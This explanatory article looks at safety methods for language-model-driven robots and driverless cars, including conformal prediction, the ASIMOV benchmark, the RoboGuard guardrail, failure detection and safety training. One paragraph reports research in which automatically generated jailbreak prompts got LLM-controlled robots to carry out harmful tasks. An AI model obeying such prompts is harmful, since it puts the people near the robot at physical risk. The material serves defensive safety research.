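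An error rate also applies only to the software version and mix of situations for which it was measured. Waymo's August 2025 release changed how its cars behaved near school buses, so earlier measurements of that behaviour no longer applied. A rate measured on ordinary streets may be almost useless for predicting errors in traffic breaks, which the cars rarely encounter.

Waymo has a lot of statistical evidence, and Potter cites its figures of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes causing injuries than human drivers. These results are important, but the eleven incidents in closed lanes don't affect them because nobody crashed. To measure whether cars obey orders, Waymo or its regulators would have to count orders as well as crashes.

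### When a robot should ask

Some statistical guarantees don't require knowing the error rate in advance. *Conformal prediction*, for example, uses cases with known answers to set how cautious a system should be. Allen Ren and colleagues applied it to robots in their 2023 paper "Robots That Ask For Help".

In one example, somebody asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. A language model lists possible actions and gives each a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be right. The robot keeps every action whose score is above a threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise it asks a person.

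Conformal prediction sets the threshold. Suppose the researchers have 99 situations in which they know the right action, and want the robot's list to include the right action at least 90% of the time. They rank the 99 scores of the right actions from highest to lowest and use the 90th as the threshold. The robot keeps every action that scores at least that high.

If the new situation comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its result is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so the chance that it is no higher than the 90th-lowest old result is at least 90%. This holds even if the language model's scores are poor, but a bad model produces longer lists, so the robot asks for help more often.

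However, the 90% is an average over situations. A robot could list the right action in 95% of ordinary requests and in 20% of emergencies, and still meet the target if emergencies are rare. The guarantee also fails if situations on the ward differ from those used for calibration. And somebody has to supply the right actions, so the method measures agreement with that person's judgement.

### Robots run by language models

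A language model can give a robot some of the everyday knowledge that engineers find hard to write as rules. In one common design, the model receives a request and a description of the surroundings, then writes a plan using commands such as "go to room 4". A *vision-language-action model* instead turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements.

*Semantic safety* means avoiding harm that depends on what things are and how people use them. For example, a robot can endanger a toddler by putting a cup of hot coffee within reach, even if it doesn't collide with anything. Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the ASIMOV benchmark in "Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety" (2025) to test whether models recognise such dangers. They generated undesirable situations from real scenes and hospital injury reports, then compared how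 models and people judged what a robot should do.

They also gave the models written rules of behaviour, which they called constitutions. In one process, software found situations in which a rule gave a bad result and amended the rule to deal with them. With the best generated constitution, a model agreed with people in 84.3% of cases, more often than with constitutions written by people or with none.

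The benchmark's situations were chosen to be difficult, whereas a hospital robot spends most of its day driving down corridors, so the figure doesn't mean that a robot would do something dangerous in the remaining 15.7% of its actions. But a single serious mistake on the ward could matter more than a thousand correct answers about easy cases.

A later Google DeepMind study, "Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?" (2025), introduced a second version of ASIMOV. It includes generated videos in which a safe situation becomes unsafe, and tests whether models detect the danger and when they would intervene. This is closer to what a robot has to do, since a correct warning is useless if it comes too late. However, the videos don't test whether a robot can act on what the model recognises.

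A model that can identify an action as harmful may still carry it out if someone words the request cleverly. "Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots" (Robey et al., 2024) reports that automatically generated prompts got three robot systems controlled by language models, including a commercial robot dog, to carry out every type of harmful task tested. The models are old by now, but the result shows why a hospital shouldn't rely only on a model's answers to questions about safety.

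### Guardrails that write their own formulas

Some of the same researchers then built RoboGuard, which checks a language model's plan before the robot carries it out. Zachary Ravichandran and colleagues described it in "Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots" (2025). On the ward, it would work roughly like this:

1. The hospital writes general rules in English, such as "do not block emergency exits".
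2. The robot maintains a map that labels rooms, doors and objects.
3. A second language model, which doesn't receive the user's request, combines the rules with the map. If door 4 is an emergency exit, it writes a formula that forbids the robot from stopping there.
4. If the proposed plan violates the formula, software uses synthesis to find a plan that satisfies it and stays as close as possible to the user's wishes.

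Keeping the request away from the second model makes it harder for an attacker to change the rules. It also lets the formulas change with the surroundings, so an engineer doesn't have to write a new formula for every door.

In experiments with deliberately malicious requests, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robots carried out from 92% to less than 2.5%, without making them worse at safe tasks. These results were measured only for the attacks and environments in the experiments. The synthesis step guarantees that the approved plan satisfies the formulas, but the system assumes that the map is correct, that the second model has translated the rules properly, and that the robot can carry out the plan.

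A mistake in the map can therefore make the guardrail fail without any attack. If the map labels door 4 as a cupboard, nothing in the map would lead the second model to mention it, and the robot can block the exit with a plan that satisfies every formula. At the traffic break, a similar guardrail would have needed a map with the label "lane closed by police". If the car's perception could have supplied that label reliably, much of the problem would already have been solved.

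Translating rules into formulas is a separate source of error, as it was in Bayat and colleagues' system. RoboGuard's second model has to interpret the surroundings as well as the rule, and there may not be time for anyone to confirm each formula before the robot moves.

### Models that produce movements directly

A vision-language-action model is harder to check in this way because it may never produce a plan. It can have billions of parameters, and it outputs a series of small movements. A shield can still limit the robot's speed near people, but the same movement towards a cup could begin either tidying up or handing hot coffee to a child.

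Engineers can try to detect failures during the task. In "SAFE: Multitask Failure Detection for Vision-Language-Action Models" (2025), Qiao Gu and colleagues trained a detector on a vision-language-action model's internal activations, recorded while the model succeeded or failed at various tasks. The detector calculates a score as the robot works and raises an alarm if the score gets too high, so the robot can stop or ask for help.

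The researchers used conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold from successful attempts. This limits how often a new successful attempt triggers a false alarm, if it resembles the earlier ones. It doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses, so researchers have to measure that. Someone must also define success. If the person who labelled the attempts counted every delivered cup of coffee as a success, the detector would have no basis for flagging a delivery to a toddler.

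Training can also reduce harmful behaviour. In "SafeVLA" (2025), Borong Zhang and colleagues penalised a model for unsafe actions during training in simulation. Its total penalty for safety violations was about 84% lower than with an earlier method, and its success rate at the tasks was slightly higher. This large improvement was measured using penalties that the researchers defined, and the remaining violations show that the training doesn't guarantee safety.

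### Sending orders as data

For some orders, removing the need for visual recognition may be easier. California's rules now let emergency officials send an electronic request to a driverless fleet's operator, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The operator must then direct its cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes.

A car can compare its position with a boundary on a map much more reliably than it can interpret a swerving patrol car. A monitor could block any route into the area, and engineers could prove that it does so whenever the car's position estimate is accurate. Software can also check a digital signature to establish who sent the request, whereas a camera image can't establish whether someone in uniform is a police officer.

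Waymo has taken a similar approach to planned roadworks. Besides updating its cars' perception, it introduced measures to identify planned construction zones better and to let remote staff give more help if a car enters one. These measures depend on somebody knowing about the closure and recording it correctly.

They are less useful for debris that has just fallen onto a freeway. Officers would have to send a request with the right boundary as well as turn on their lights. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels more than 3 kilometres in two minutes, so it could reach the debris before the deadline. The car would still have to recognise that the officer in the patrol car ahead was signalling it to stay back.
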